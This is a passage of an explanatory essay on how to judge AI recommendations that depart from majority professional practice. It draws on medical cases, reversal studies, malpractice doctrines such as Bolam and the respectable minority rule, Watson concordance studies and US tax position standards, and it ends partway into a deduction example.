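# When an AI recommendation departs from majority professional practice: how to judge whether it is reasonable to act on

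## What counts as a departure from majority practice

Doctors, tax advisers, lawyers and engineers now consult AI systems about individual cases, and sometimes get advice that most of their colleagues would not follow. Someone then has to decide, before knowing how the case will turn out, whether acting on that advice is defensible. Most of the documented cases and data come from medicine.

Joseph Coates, a patient in Washington State, had POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder. Few treatments offered him any hope of remission, and he had become too sick for the main one, a stem cell transplant. His girlfriend wrote to David Fajgenbaum, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania whom the couple had met at a rare disease summit. According to Penn Medicine's *Doctors Told Him He Was Going to Die*, Fajgenbaum proposed a combination of chemotherapy, immunotherapy and steroids that came from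 an AI model trained to find new uses for existing drugs. Nobody had tested the combination on this disorder, as OODA Loop's item of the same title notes, so Fajgenbaum and the treating doctors had to choose without knowing whether it would work. Coates began responding within a week, was healthy enough for the transplant after four months, and is now in remission.

### Practice, guidelines and evidence

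*Majority practice* means what most competent practitioners in a field would do in the case at hand, whether or not a guideline recommends it. A *departing recommendation* is an AI recommendation that differs from majority practice. Neither definition assumes that the majority is right. Majority practice, official guidelines and the best available evidence can all differ from one another, though people often treat them as the same.

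Majority practice has differed from a guideline on treating small blood clots in the lung. A pulmonary embolism is a clot lodged in the lung's arteries, and a *subsegmental* one sits only in the small outer branches. The usual treatment is anticoagulation (blood thinners), which raises the risk of bleeding. In 2016 the American College of Chest Physicians cautiously suggested that selected low-risk patients with subsegmental clots have structured surveillance instead, meaning close follow-up and repeat ultrasound of the legs. *Prevalence of and Eligibility for Surveillance Without Anticoagulation* (Rouleau, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) examined what doctors at 21 medical centers in Northern California did over the next five years. Of 229 lower-risk patients, 223 started anticoagulants straight away and one had the surveillance. Most of the 229 did not meet the guideline's conditions,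 but of the 35 who did, by the researchers' version of the criteria, 33 also started on the drugs. An AI system that suggested surveillance for those 35 would have been following the guideline and departing from majority practice.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) includes one case in which guidelines conflicted with later evidence and another in which everyday practice went further than the evidence supported. In the first, national stroke guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent clots in the leg veins. A 2009 trial with about 2,500 stroke patients then found clots in 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, with more adverse events among the wearers (5% against 1%). In the second, surgeons in the United States trim torn knee cartilage in more than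 465,000 patients a year, by one estimate. A 2013 trial in patients who had both a tear and osteoarthritis found no significant difference in physical function after six months between surgery and starting with physical therapy.

Guideline writers also change their minds. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* counts 11 reversals by specialist societies in a sample of 129 guidelines. The objection that an AI contradicts the standard approach is therefore incomplete until someone specifies whether the standard is what colleagues do, what a committee wrote or what the trials support.

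### Minority, novel and unsettled

A departing recommendation is *minority* if some practitioners already do what it recommends, and *novel* if nobody does. Withholding anticoagulants from a carefully chosen patient is a minority practice. The drug combination for Coates was novel, but the individual drugs were not, so doctors knew something about the side effects. The distinction matters because a reviewer of a minority practice can find practitioners who will explain it and patients whose outcomes can be counted. For a novel recommendation, the reviewer has only the reasoning and any indirect evidence.

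Some advice looks like a departure from majority practice when no majority practice exists. Patients in septic shock, a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection, first get the drug norepinephrine. Guidelines suggest considering a second drug, vasopressin, if that is not enough, but leave the timing open. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, examined 10,217 such patients in three sets of American hospital records. Clinicians had started vasopressin in 31% of patients overall, but only 20% in one dataset and nearly half in another. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* trial describes a 13-hospital study that compares starting vasopressin at a low dose of the other drugs with starting it at a dose four times as high, a sign that the profession has not settled on when to start.

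The rule that Kalimouttou and colleagues' algorithm learned would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients, far more than doctors did on average. This does not show that most intensive care doctors would have withheld the drug from a particular patient at a particular hour, because the records contain only what one team did for that patient. To find out what the majority would do, a hospital would have to ask a number of doctors about the case.

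An ordinary disagreement between a clinician and an AI system also doesn't establish that the AI departed from majority practice, because the clinician may be the one out of step with the profession. The 2026 review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes a set of 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose the AI's top-ranked diagnosis 60.9% of the time and some diagnosis on its list 84.2% of the time. The clinicians could see the AI's output when choosing a diagnosis, so these figures measure agreement, not accuracy.

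### What each kind of system gives a reviewer to inspect

How well anyone can examine a departing recommendation depends on what the system produces along with it.

A **classifier** sorts cases into categories and returns a score. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The doctor suspects the gut and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the system flags a high probability of a cardiac event and advises immediate admission. A reviewer can check the classifier's inputs, its score and how many of the earlier patients who scored this high had a cardiac event, but has no argument to examine. The cut-off at which the score triggers an alarm needs separate review, because a hospital that sets it low accepts many needless admissions in order to miss few heart attacks. The doctor and the system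 might both estimate the risk at 15% and still differ on whether that is high enough to admit someone.

A **treatment policy** is a rule that maps a patient's current state to an action. Kalimouttou and colleagues derived theirs from hospital records by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a rule to maximize total numerical reward. A reviewer can inspect the whole setup. Each hour, the rule uses 14 changing measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and fixed facts about the patient to recommend whether to start vasopressin. The reward combines survival with changes in blood pressure, organ function, blood lactate and norepinephrine dose. The researchers also estimated how much each measurement contributed to a recommendation to start.

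Because the setup is explicit, critics can examine it. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy loses 20 points for a death and gains 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, so small rewards repeated over many hours could outweigh the penalty for a death. The paper also lists what the data left out, including antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. The policy cannot provide a clinical rationale for starting the drug in this patient now.

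A **language model** gives reasons for its advice in ordinary prose, so a reviewer can check each claim. Suppose a language model recommended anticoagulants for a small subsegmental clot because untreated pulmonary embolism kills up to 30% of patients. That figure is real for acute pulmonary embolism in general, but it is a poor guide to small clots. *Integrated management of acute pulmonary embolism and the post-pulmonary embolism syndrome* (2026) cites a study of 266 patients with subsegmental clots who went without anticoagulants, of whom 3.1% had another clot within 90 days. A reviewer who knows the field would catch the mismatch. But the stated reasons may be a plausible account written to accompany the answer rather than what produced it, in which case confirming or refuting them tells the reviewer less about the recommendation than it seems to.

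### Where the disagreement comes from

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) argues that people should work out what kind of disagreement they have before trying to settle it. Its example is a 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease who arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small subsegmental embolism. An imaginary system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as human clinicians and has been in routine use for over five years, recommends full-dose anticoagulation. Dr. Parker, an experienced doctor, prefers no drugs and close monitoring.

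PE-TER and Dr. Parker may be using *different evidence*. PE-TER might rely mainly on the scan, while Dr. Parker can see that the patient is stable and has heard the patient's worries about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them. Or they may have the same evidence but give it *different weight*. Even if PE-TER's data include the bleeding history, they may differ on how much it should count against the danger from the clot, and Pozzi and colleagues doubt that there is an objective baseline for acceptable risk. Finally, the recommendations may reflect *different values*. Both are cautious, but PE-TER's guards against a dangerous embolism and Dr. Parker's against a dangerous bleed, and the patient should have some say in which is worse to risk.

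These sources overlap in practice, since deciding how heavily to count a possible bleed is already partly a value judgment. It is still useful to distinguish them because each needs a different response. A missing fact can be entered into the system, and a dispute about weight requires better data on outcomes, but no amount of data will settle a difference in values. How easily a doctor can see a system's values also depends on the kind of system. In the vasopressin policy they are visible as points for death and points for dose, while in a classifier they may be in the cut-off, where a doctor at the bedside is unlikely to look.

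Pozzi and colleagues say little about whether Dr. Parker or the AI is departing from majority practice. Going by the California figures, it is probably Dr. Parker, so a doctor who overrules an AI is not necessarily following majority practice. Nearly every lower-risk patient in California got anticoagulants, though the researchers had no data on bleeding risk, and this patient's bleeding history might well persuade other doctors to agree with Parker. Specialists regard monitoring as an option. *Personalized anticoagulant therapy in venous thromboembolism* (2026) accepts it for selected low-risk patients with a high risk of bleeding. *Integrated management* is stricter and requires a single clot confirmed by expert review, clear ultrasounds of both legs, adequate heart and lung reserve, no active cancer or other persistent risk factor, and assured follow-up. The case description does not establish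 whether the patient meets all of these criteria. A randomized trial of the question, CTIS's *Clinical Surveillance vs. Anticoagulation for Low-risk Patients with Isolated Subsegmental Pulmonary Embolism*, was still recruiting in 2026.

### How often the majority has been wrong

The barrister Robert Kellar writes in *Counsel* magazine that early adopters of medical AI might defend its departures from majority practice by arguing that the technology is meant to find flaws in conventional wisdom. A system that always agreed with the majority would add little.

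The best numbers on how often conventional wisdom fails come from studies of *medical reversals*. A reversal happens when researchers test a practice already in use and find it no better than an earlier or lesser one. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested an established one. Those 363 articles produced 146 reversals (40.2%) and 138 reaffirmations (38.0%), and the rest were inconclusive.

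Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched three leading journals, mostly issues from 2003 to 2017, and found 396 reversals. That is 6% of the 7,036 articles they reviewed, 13% of the 3,017 randomized trials, and about 24% of the 1,644 trials that tested an established practice. Only the 24% is comparable with the earlier 40%. The figure is lower still in cancer medicine, where *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals against 495 trials of established practices, or about 13%.

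The 13% and 40% figures are rates among practices that somebody thought worth testing, since researchers tend to run trials where they already have doubts, and editors choose which results to print. They therefore can't be used as the range of odds that an AI is right when it departs from majority practice. Prasad and colleagues' own data show how misleading such a rate can be when applied more widely. Of the 981 articles that tested a *new* practice, 756 (77%) found it better than the existing one, but that doesn't mean three in four new ideas in medicine work.

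Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if it appeared in guidelines or if they could show that doctors used it outside trials, even when use was not widespread. Some of their reversals may therefore concern practices that most doctors never adopted. A reversal also supports only one particular alternative, often doing less. The stockings trial, for example, is a good reason to leave the stockings off, but it is not evidence for some third treatment that an AI system recommends.

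The chance that a departure is right depends on how the system behaves as well as on how often the majority is wrong. Suppose majority practice is wrong in 240 of 1,000 cases, and the AI departs in half of those 240, always with the right alternative. That makes 120 good departures. If it also departs in 20% of the 760 cases where the majority is right, it adds 152 bad ones, and any given departure has a 44% chance of being right. If it departs in only 5% of those 760 cases, it adds 38 bad ones, and the chance rises to 76%. The whole difference comes from how often the system departs when it should not, which no study of medical reversals measures.

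### Three separate questions

Arguments about recommendations that depart from majority practice often go wrong by confusing whether the advice was correct, whether it was reasonable to act on, and who is responsible for it.

Advice is correct if the recommended action serves the patient better than the alternative would have. People often never find out whether advice for a single patient was correct, because they don't see what the alternative would have done.

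Reasonableness depends on what the people deciding knew, or could have found out, at the time. When Fajgenbaum made his proposal, Coates was close to death and too sick for a transplant. If Coates had died anyway, the doctors' decision would have been just as reasonable. Likewise, a doctor who follows an alarming score without looking at the patient hasn't acted reasonably, even if the score turns out to be right.

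The law and institutions determine who answers for the decision, and they can hold someone responsible who was not at fault. Kellar discusses making healthcare providers strictly liable for harm from medical AI, which means liable without proof that anyone was careless. Under such a rule, a hospital could owe compensation for a decision that every doctor involved had good reason to make.

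## Whether a responsible body of professionals would support it

Courts have long had to judge professionals who departed from majority practice. Many use a *peer-agreement standard*, judging conduct by whether a responsible group of fellow professionals would accept it. This is a sensible first check on an AI recommendation that departs from majority practice, because a hospital can apply it before anyone knows the outcome, using only the literature and the opinions of other practitioners.

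### Bolam, and why a minority can pass

The best-known version of this test comes from an English trial, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). In 1954, John Bolam was treated for depression with electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain to cause a seizure. The doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, and the nurses did little to hold him down beyond steadying his shoulders and chin. The seizure drove both thigh bones through their sockets and fractured his pelvis on each side. Bolam argued that the hospital should have given him a relaxant or at least restrained him, and should have warned him of the risk.

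The doctors who testified disagreed about whether to use relaxants. Bolam's expert, Dr. Randall, had given one to every patient since 1953, but accepted that a large body of competent doctors did not. The hospital's consultant put the risk of fracture at 1 in 10,000 and thought the drugs were more dangerous. Of the eight deaths after the therapy that he could list, at least five followed treatment with a relaxant and one followed treatment without. This was weak evidence that relaxants were more dangerous, because the hospital gave them only to selected patients, such as those with arthritis or a recent fracture, and nobody compared the deaths with the number of patients treated each way.

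The judge, McNair, told the jury that a doctor is not negligent merely because other doctors disagree with the practice he followed, if a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts it as proper. The jury found for the hospital.

A minority can satisfy this test because the jury does not have to decide which practice is better. McNair said there may be "one or more perfectly proper standards", and a doctor has to meet only one of them, however many doctors prefer another. But he also said that doctors cannot cling to an old technique against substantially all informed opinion, and that believing a technique is best is no defense without reasonable grounds. The jury also had to judge the treatment by what doctors knew in 1954, not 1957. In 1997 the House of Lords added, in *Bolitho*, that the supporting opinion must withstand logical analysis.

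McNair gave no minimum size for a responsible body, and English courts have accepted very small ones. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995) the Court of Appeal accepted the opinion of about 11 specialist spinal surgeons, in a country with more than 1,000 orthopedic surgeons and neurosurgeons.

### How large a minority American courts require

American courts traditionally measured doctors against customary practice, but made an exception when the profession was divided. Under the "respectable minority" rule, a doctor is not liable for choosing a treatment that a respectable minority of physicians approves. The closely related "two schools of thought" doctrine protects a doctor who follows one of several accepted schools. *Panacea or Pandora's Box* (Brown, 1993) traces how Pennsylvania's courts disagreed for decades about how many supporters a school needs to qualify.

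Pennsylvania's Supreme Court settled the wording of the test in *Jones v. Chidester* (1992). Dr. Chidester had operated on Billy Jones's leg using a tourniquet that he inflated and deflated at intervals, and Jones was left with permanent nerve damage. The trial judge told the jury that a surgeon is not liable for following a course of treatment that a "reputable and respected body" of experts supports, and the jury found for Chidester. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the instruction did not say that a "considerable number" of recognized and respected professionals in the field must support the treatment. The court reasoned that the supporters' reputation safeguards the quality of the treatment, while their number shows that the profession accepts it.

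A considerable number need not be a majority, and the court set no figure. The doctor has to prove the support, usually through expert witnesses, and the jury decides whether it is enough. An earlier Pennsylvania case, *Brannan v. Lankenau Hospital* (1980), had held that the support of a "small respected body" was not enough. The support of eleven spinal surgeons, which satisfied the English court, might therefore have been insufficient in Pennsylvania.

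Jurors have little evidence of how many doctors support a treatment. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, observes that experts often have no way to know what fraction of doctors would have acted as the defendant did. The Texas Supreme Court avoided this problem in *Hood v. Phillips* (1977), a case about a surgeon who removed a small sensory organ from the neck of a patient with emphysema. The court rejected both counting rules because they might lead jurors to think that a poll of the profession sets the standard. The Texas test is whether a reasonable and prudent doctor would have given the treatment in similar circumstances. Brown prefers this rule because it leaves room for experimental treatment.

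The Pennsylvania doctrine is also limited to disagreements about treatment. In *D'Angelis v. Zakuto* (1989), an appeals court held that it does not cover disagreements about diagnosis. A Pennsylvania doctor who accepted an AI system's unusual diagnosis therefore could not rely on the doctrine, even if many colleagues agreed with the diagnosis.

### The statutory version in New South Wales

Under section 5O of New South Wales's Civil Liability Act 2002, members of any profession are not liable in negligence if they prove that they acted in a way that was, at the time, "widely accepted in Australia by peer professional opinion as competent professional practice". An opinion does not have to be universal to be widely accepted, and two conflicting opinions can both qualify. A court can disregard an opinion it considers irrational. The defense does not cover warnings about the risk of death or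 injury, which section 5P leaves to the ordinary law.

"Widely accepted" is a stricter test than McNair's "responsible body", and a practice used by only a few specialists could fail it. But in *Dean v Pope* (2022), the state's Court of Appeal held that a professional does not have to identify an established practice that matches the conduct. It is enough that peers would have widely accepted the conduct as competent. This matters when an AI system recommends something new, which peers might accept even if they do not yet do it themselves.

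### When following custom is no defense

Peer agreement can also protect a practice that the whole profession should have dropped. The classic American example is the *T.J. Hooper* case. In March 1928, the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed storm warnings that would have sent them to shelter. The owners argued that most tugs did not carry radios. Judge Learned Hand held them liable in 1932, writing that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt useful new equipment. He also noted that there was no settled custom on radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, although people often cite the case as one where a court overrode an industry's custom.

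*Helling v. Carey* (1974) applied the same idea to doctors. Barbara Helling, aged 32, lost much of her sight to glaucoma that her ophthalmologists had not tested for. The profession did not routinely test patients under 40, since only about 1 in 25,000 people of that age had the disease. The jury found for the doctors, but the Washington Supreme Court held them negligent as a matter of law because the test was cheap and harmless and the loss of sight was permanent.

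Few courts have followed *Helling*. The current statement of American doctrine is the medical malpractice volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, approved in 2024. Restatements do not bind courts, but judges often rely on them. According to the Healthcare Perspectives Blog, a comment in the volume calls *Helling* "anomalous". Section 5 defines reasonable care as the level of care, skill and knowledge that comparable providers would regard as competent in similar circumstances. Those circumstances include the state of medical knowledge, available resources and whether standards differ between groups of providers.

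Section 5 therefore bases the standard on what doctors regard as competent, which may differ from what they usually do. Peters, who advised the drafters, supports the change because a standard based on custom threatens defensible innovation and protects obsolete practice. An early draft presumed that custom sets the standard. After strong opposition, mostly from the plaintiffs' side, the drafters removed that presumption but kept comments describing prevailing practice as usually competent.

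Hall (2026), one of the restatement's drafters, writes in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* that the *T.J. Hooper* principle does not fully apply to professionals. If they agree on how to do something, a jury may not second-guess them. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) predicts that many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

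The restatement gives written guidelines special weight, which could help a doctor who follows a minority recommendation. Under section 6(b), evidence that a doctor followed a relevant and authoritative guideline can be enough for a jury to find that the care met an acceptable alternative standard. Hall gives the example of a doctor who follows a federal task force's guideline and tells a low-risk patient that she does not need a mammogram every year. Twenty months after her last scan, she learns that she has advanced breast cancer. The doctor can use the guideline as a defense. The patient cannot win merely by citing another organization's advice to screen annually, because there is often more than one reasonable approach.

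In *A Bridge Too Far*, Stewart and Peck (2025) object that this is one-sided and that many guidelines conflict with one another or come from groups with interests of their own. Hall replies that patients can still call experts to attack a guideline. A guideline that supports an AI recommendation is useful evidence, but its authors and their interests need checking too.

### Applying the test to an AI recommendation

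These rules translate into a procedure that a hospital or a professional firm could follow before acting.

**The question should be narrow.** "Is it acceptable to monitor a pulmonary embolism?" is too broad. A more usable question is "Would a responsible specialist withhold anticoagulants from this patient, who has a single subsegmental clot, clear leg ultrasounds, no cancer and assured follow-up?" In *Bolam*, Dr. Randall conceded that a competent doctor could leave out relaxants, and that a competent body of opinion opposed restraint, but he thought it foolhardy to use neither. Professionals who support each part of a plan may therefore not support the whole, which is especially relevant when an AI system proposes a new combination of familiar drugs.

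The peers should be people who treat this condition in comparable circumstances. The choice of peers can decide the result, since eleven spinal surgeons are a large share of their subspecialty but a tiny share of all surgeons. It can also introduce bias. Peters cites research in which cardiologists who perform invasive procedures recommended them far more often than cardiologists who do not. So when an AI system recommends an operation, the reviewer should also ask specialists who manage the condition without surgery.

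Guidelines, trials and published expert statements can show that a school of thought supports the recommendation, provided that the patient meets their conditions. In 2016 the American College of Chest Physicians cautiously suggested surveillance, which would count in favor of that option for the clot patient even though nearly all the California doctors gave anticoagulants. A trial that is still recruiting cannot show which treatment is better, but it suggests that its investigators consider both acceptable for eligible patients.

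**Reviewers should ask practitioners without revealing that an AI made the proposal.** A doctor who knows the source may let distrust of AI, or too much trust in it, affect their judgment of the treatment. The reviewer can describe the case, list the realistic options in random order and have each practitioner answer alone. Each should be asked what they would do and which of the other options they would accept from a competent colleague. The first question measures majority practice and the second measures peer agreement. Reviewers who ask only the first will mistake many acceptable minority treatments for unacceptable ones.

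One or two opinions are not enough to show whether a responsible body of professionals would support a recommendation. Testing Treatments' *When practitioners disagree* describes how the researcher Iain Chalmers broke an ankle on holiday in the United States, where a surgeon planned six weeks in plaster. A few days later, a British surgeon said without hesitation that plaster would be wholly inappropriate. Small samples can also miss a minority view. If 10% of specialists would accept a treatment, a reviewer who asks five specialists at random has a 59% chance of finding no supporter. If the reviewer asks twenty, the chance falls to 12%.

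The record should list everyone the reviewer asked, what each person answered, and why. Otherwise a determined reviewer can keep asking until someone agrees. If only 2% of specialists would accept a treatment, asking fifty of them gives a 64% chance of finding at least one who does. The Pennsylvania court wanted a considerable number of supporters partly to prevent defenses built this way. An objection such as "not with this patient's kidneys" may also identify a fact the AI system lacked. A record dated before treatment shows what people thought without hindsight.

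There is rarely time for all this in an emergency. A hospital can do much of it in advance for recommendations it expects to see repeatedly, such as starting vasopressin early in septic shock. The doctor at the bedside then checks whether the patient fits the case the specialists considered.

### Why a novel recommendation fails

Surveillance for a carefully selected patient with a clot is a minority recommendation, but a guideline supports it and some specialists accept it. A doctor who follows an AI system's suggestion to monitor such a patient therefore has a good argument under *Bolam*, although a doctor in Pennsylvania would also have to show that enough professionals support it.

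If the test requires an existing practice, a novel recommendation will always fail, however strong the reasons for it, because no practitioners follow it yet. Brilliant and dangerous ideas would both fail, so a reviewer can learn almost nothing from the result about whether the idea is good.

Courts have sometimes allowed new treatments. In *Simms v Simms* (2002), two teenagers were dying of variant CJD, a brain disease with no effective treatment, and their parents wanted them to have a drug that nobody had tested in people with the disease. The English judge, Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, allowed it, writing that "the Bolam test ought not to be allowed to inhibit medical progress". Under the New South Wales and Texas rules, and arguably the restatement, experts can also testify that a new treatment was acceptable for this patient even though nobody had used it before. Joseph Coates's doctors,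 treating a dying man who had few options left, could have sought that kind of support. But experts who have never seen a treatment used are judging the reasoning behind it, so their approval is weaker evidence than that of doctors who have used it.

People disagree about whether the test should be this hard on new ideas. One argument for it is that it protects patients. As Kellar describes it, the simple answer is that a computer's guidance cannot replace clinical judgment, so doctors should always stay within what a responsible body supports. The harms of most new ideas have had no chance to emerge, and an AI system can produce such ideas far faster than anyone can run trials. Peer review is often the only barrier between an untested idea and a patient, but it is imperfect because doctors can accept a treatment that turns out to be unsafe. Peters points to the diet drug combination fen-phen,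 which became a common off-label treatment and caused devastating injuries.

The opposite reply is that the test locks in existing errors. If doctors are legally safe only when they do what colleagues already accept, few will try anything new, and accepted practice will rarely change. University physicians have told Peters that they felt legally safer using scientifically discredited practices along with everyone else than departing from them. In a worse case, cancer doctors were so sure of the benefits of radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and the chest muscles beneath it, that they prevented trials of it for decades. Meanwhile, thousands of women had the operation, which turned out to be no better than less drastic ones. An AI system that recommended smaller operations in those years would have failed a peer-agreement test.

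Both replies are partly right, and their disagreement depends largely on what happens after a recommendation fails the test. If nobody may then act on it, the test will preserve mistakes like radical mastectomy. For novel recommendations, it is better to require stronger reasoning and outcome evidence, and perhaps a formal trial. Patients then keep most of the protection, and good ideas can still be adopted. A recommendation that peers have examined and rejected for stated reasons should not be treated the same way, because their objections are evidence against it.

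### Whose agreement counts

*Bolam* assumes that a doctor made the decision and that other doctors can judge it. If an AI system recommended the treatment, the relevant peers could be doctors who would choose the same treatment or doctors who would rely on the same system. In *The Consequences of the AI Act and Proposed AI Liability Directive*, Haden (2024) reasons that if a doctor is among the first to use a new system and a patient is injured, the patient would have to show under *Bolam* that other doctors would not have used it. Haden adds that once most doctors rely on a system, declining to use it might become a breach of duty.

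Most professionals may use a tool even though few would follow a particular recommendation it makes. Suppose that 90% of hospitals use a sepsis tool, but almost no specialist would give the drug it has just recommended to a patient with a particular heart condition. The tool's popularity shows that consulting it was normal, but does little to defend giving the drug.

A better argument for counting reliance as support compares the AI to a senior colleague. Quinn, in *Adapting to the Future*, notes that under an English case, *Wilsher*, an inexperienced doctor can meet the duty of care by seeking help from a knowledgeable senior colleague, and asks whether consulting an AI could have the same effect. But a senior colleague is a licensed member of the profession who has a duty to the patient, can examine the patient, and can be judged by a court by the same standard. An AI system has none of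 these features, and agreement among several AI systems would not make them a body of professional opinion.

Reviewers should therefore start with peers who would choose or accept the treatment. Peers who use the tool help answer a different question, whether it was reasonable to take this recommendation seriously. Their evidence is most useful when it shows that competent colleagues rely on this system for this kind of decision, in patients like this one, and specifies which checks they make first. If those colleagues routinely override the system's unusual recommendations, their use of it counts against following this one.

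### Scoring AI by agreement with doctors

Developers have often used peer agreement to evaluate whole systems as well as single recommendations. The best-known example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which IBM no longer sells. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it to suggest cancer treatments. Hospitals elsewhere then measured *concordance*, the share of cases in which its suggestions matched their own doctors' recommendations.

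Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and Breast Cancer Treatment Recommendations*, compared Watson's recommendations with those of a panel of specialists at a hospital in Bengaluru, India. The two agreed in 93% of 638 breast cancers. The researchers counted agreement whenever the panel's choice was among the treatments Watson listed as "recommended" or "for consideration", so it did not have to be Watson's first choice.

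Results for other cancers were very different. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China*, found 96% concordance for ovarian cancer, 64% for colon cancer and 12% for stomach cancer. They attributed much of the disagreement to differences between countries in which drugs are available and how common each cancer is. The 12% figure shows that Watson's suggestions for stomach cancer usually did not fit local practice, but not whether patients would have done better with Watson's treatments or their doctors'.

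Concordance studies cannot answer that question because they treat the doctors' choice as the correct answer. Suppose a panel picks the best treatment in 80 of 100 cases. A system that copies the panel every time scores 100% and is right in 80 cases. Another system matches the panel in those 80, finds the best treatment in 15 of the other 20 and repeats the panel's mistake in the last five. It is right in 95 cases but scores 85%, because the 15 cases where it improves on the panel count as errors.

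The same reasoning puts a limit on what a high score can reveal. If the doctors and the system each choose one treatment, they are right or wrong together whenever they agree. Any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree:

$$\text{AI accuracy} - \text{doctors' accuracy} = P(\text{only the AI is right}) - P(\text{only the doctors are right}).$$

With 93% agreement, both terms on the right come from the remaining 7% of cases. The system could be up to seven percentage points better or worse than the doctors, and the score does not show which.

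If Watson had suggested a newer and better treatment in the Bengaluru study, the study would have counted this as agreement only once the doctors had come to prefer it too. The panel first recommended treatments between 2014 and 2016, and Watson assessed the same cases in 2016. Where the two disagreed, the panel reviewed the case again in 2016, without seeing Watson's suggestion, to allow for newer drugs and guidelines. The 93% figure reflects those revised opinions.

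Agreement scores are still useful for routine cases with well-established treatments, where a system that rarely matches specialists probably has something wrong with it. But a recommendation that departs from majority practice lowers the score even if it is an improvement, and finding out whether it is one requires comparing patient outcomes.

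## How tax, law and engineering grade minority positions

Tax advisers, trial lawyers and structural engineers work under written rules that allow positions most of their colleagues would reject, and even some that nobody has taken before, if those positions have the right kind of support. New ideas therefore have a better chance under these rules than under a test of peer agreement.

### The tax ladder

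Americans calculate their own income tax on a return, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may later challenge. A taxpayer who loses owes the unpaid tax with interest, and sometimes a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Whether the penalty applies depends partly on how much legal support the taxpayer's position had, which tax advisers grade on a scale of standards.

*Reasonable basis* is the lowest of the three main standards. Under the official definition, quoted in The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*, a "merely arguable" position fails, but a position generally passes if it is reasonably based on at least one relevant and persuasive legal authority.

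*Substantial authority* is a stricter standard. The main regulation, *Substantial understatement of income tax* (continuously updated online in the eCFR), requires the authorities for a position to have substantial weight compared with those against it. Two conflicting positions can both have substantial authority, so a position can meet the standard even if the adviser thinks the other side has the better case.

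The highest of the three standards, *more likely than not*, requires a greater than 50% chance that the position would be upheld if challenged. It is the only one with an official percentage. Practitioners often put substantial authority at about 40% and reasonable basis at about 20%, but these figures are conventions. An adviser who writes "40%" in an opinion is giving a judgment, not a measured success rate. Advisers also use other grades. Wood LLP's *Reasonable Basis Underdog* lists "not frivolous" at the bottom, and "should" and "will" above more likely than not.

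All of these grades assume that the IRS does challenge the position. An adviser can't count the chance that nobody will audit the return.

The regulation's list of authorities includes statutes, regulations, court cases, tax treaties, congressional committee reports and various IRS rulings. It excludes conclusions in treatises and journals, and the opinions of tax professionals. This is nearly the opposite of *Bolam*, since agreement among a hundred tax advisers adds nothing to a position's authority, though the cases and statutes behind their opinions can count. A novel position with no case behind it can still have substantial authority if it rests on a well-reasoned reading of the statute.

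Advisers have to weigh the authorities as well as count them. A case with materially different facts counts for little, and a ruling that includes its reasoning is more persuasive than one that gives only a result. Private IRS rulings and internal memoranda more than ten years old generally get very little weight. The taxpayer needs substantial authority either when filing the return or on the last day of the tax year, so a later court decision does not make a well-supported position unreasonable.

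### When a taxpayer has to disclose

A taxpayer with substantial authority for a deduction can usually claim it without disclosing the position, and will not owe the penalty for a substantial understatement of tax if the claim fails. A taxpayer with only a reasonable basis must disclose the position to get the same protection, usually by attaching Form 8275. The form must identify the item, its amount and the nature of the possible dispute (FBT Gibbons, *Avoiding IRS Accuracy Penalties for a Substantial Underpayment of Tax*), so writing "business expense" would not be enough.

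A position that contradicts a regulation must be disclosed on a different form, 8275-R. To avoid the penalty for disregarding the regulation, the taxpayer must also challenge its validity in good faith and with a reasonable basis, according to Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *Is Disclosure on Form 8275-R Required*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1993 changes to the accuracy-related penalty* rules out disclosure as a defense to the separate penalty for negligence.

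The rules are stricter for tax shelters, which are arrangements whose principal purpose is to avoid or evade tax. Disclosure does not reduce the understatement. An individual can reduce it only with both substantial authority and a reasonable belief that the position is more likely than not correct, and a corporation can't reduce it even with both.

A tax preparer who takes an unreasonable position can owe a penalty of $1,000 or half the fee for the return, whichever is greater, and more if the conduct was willful or reckless. Preparers must also tell clients which penalties are reasonably likely to apply and whether disclosure would avoid them.

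### An AI proposes a deduction

Suppose a freelance violinist in New York buys a 19th-century bow for $60,000, and an AI system recommends deducting the cost as business equipment. The violinist's tax preparer doubts this, because fine antique bows tend to gain value and such deductions are for equipment that wears out. The deduction would cut the violinist's tax for the year from $40,000 to $25,000.

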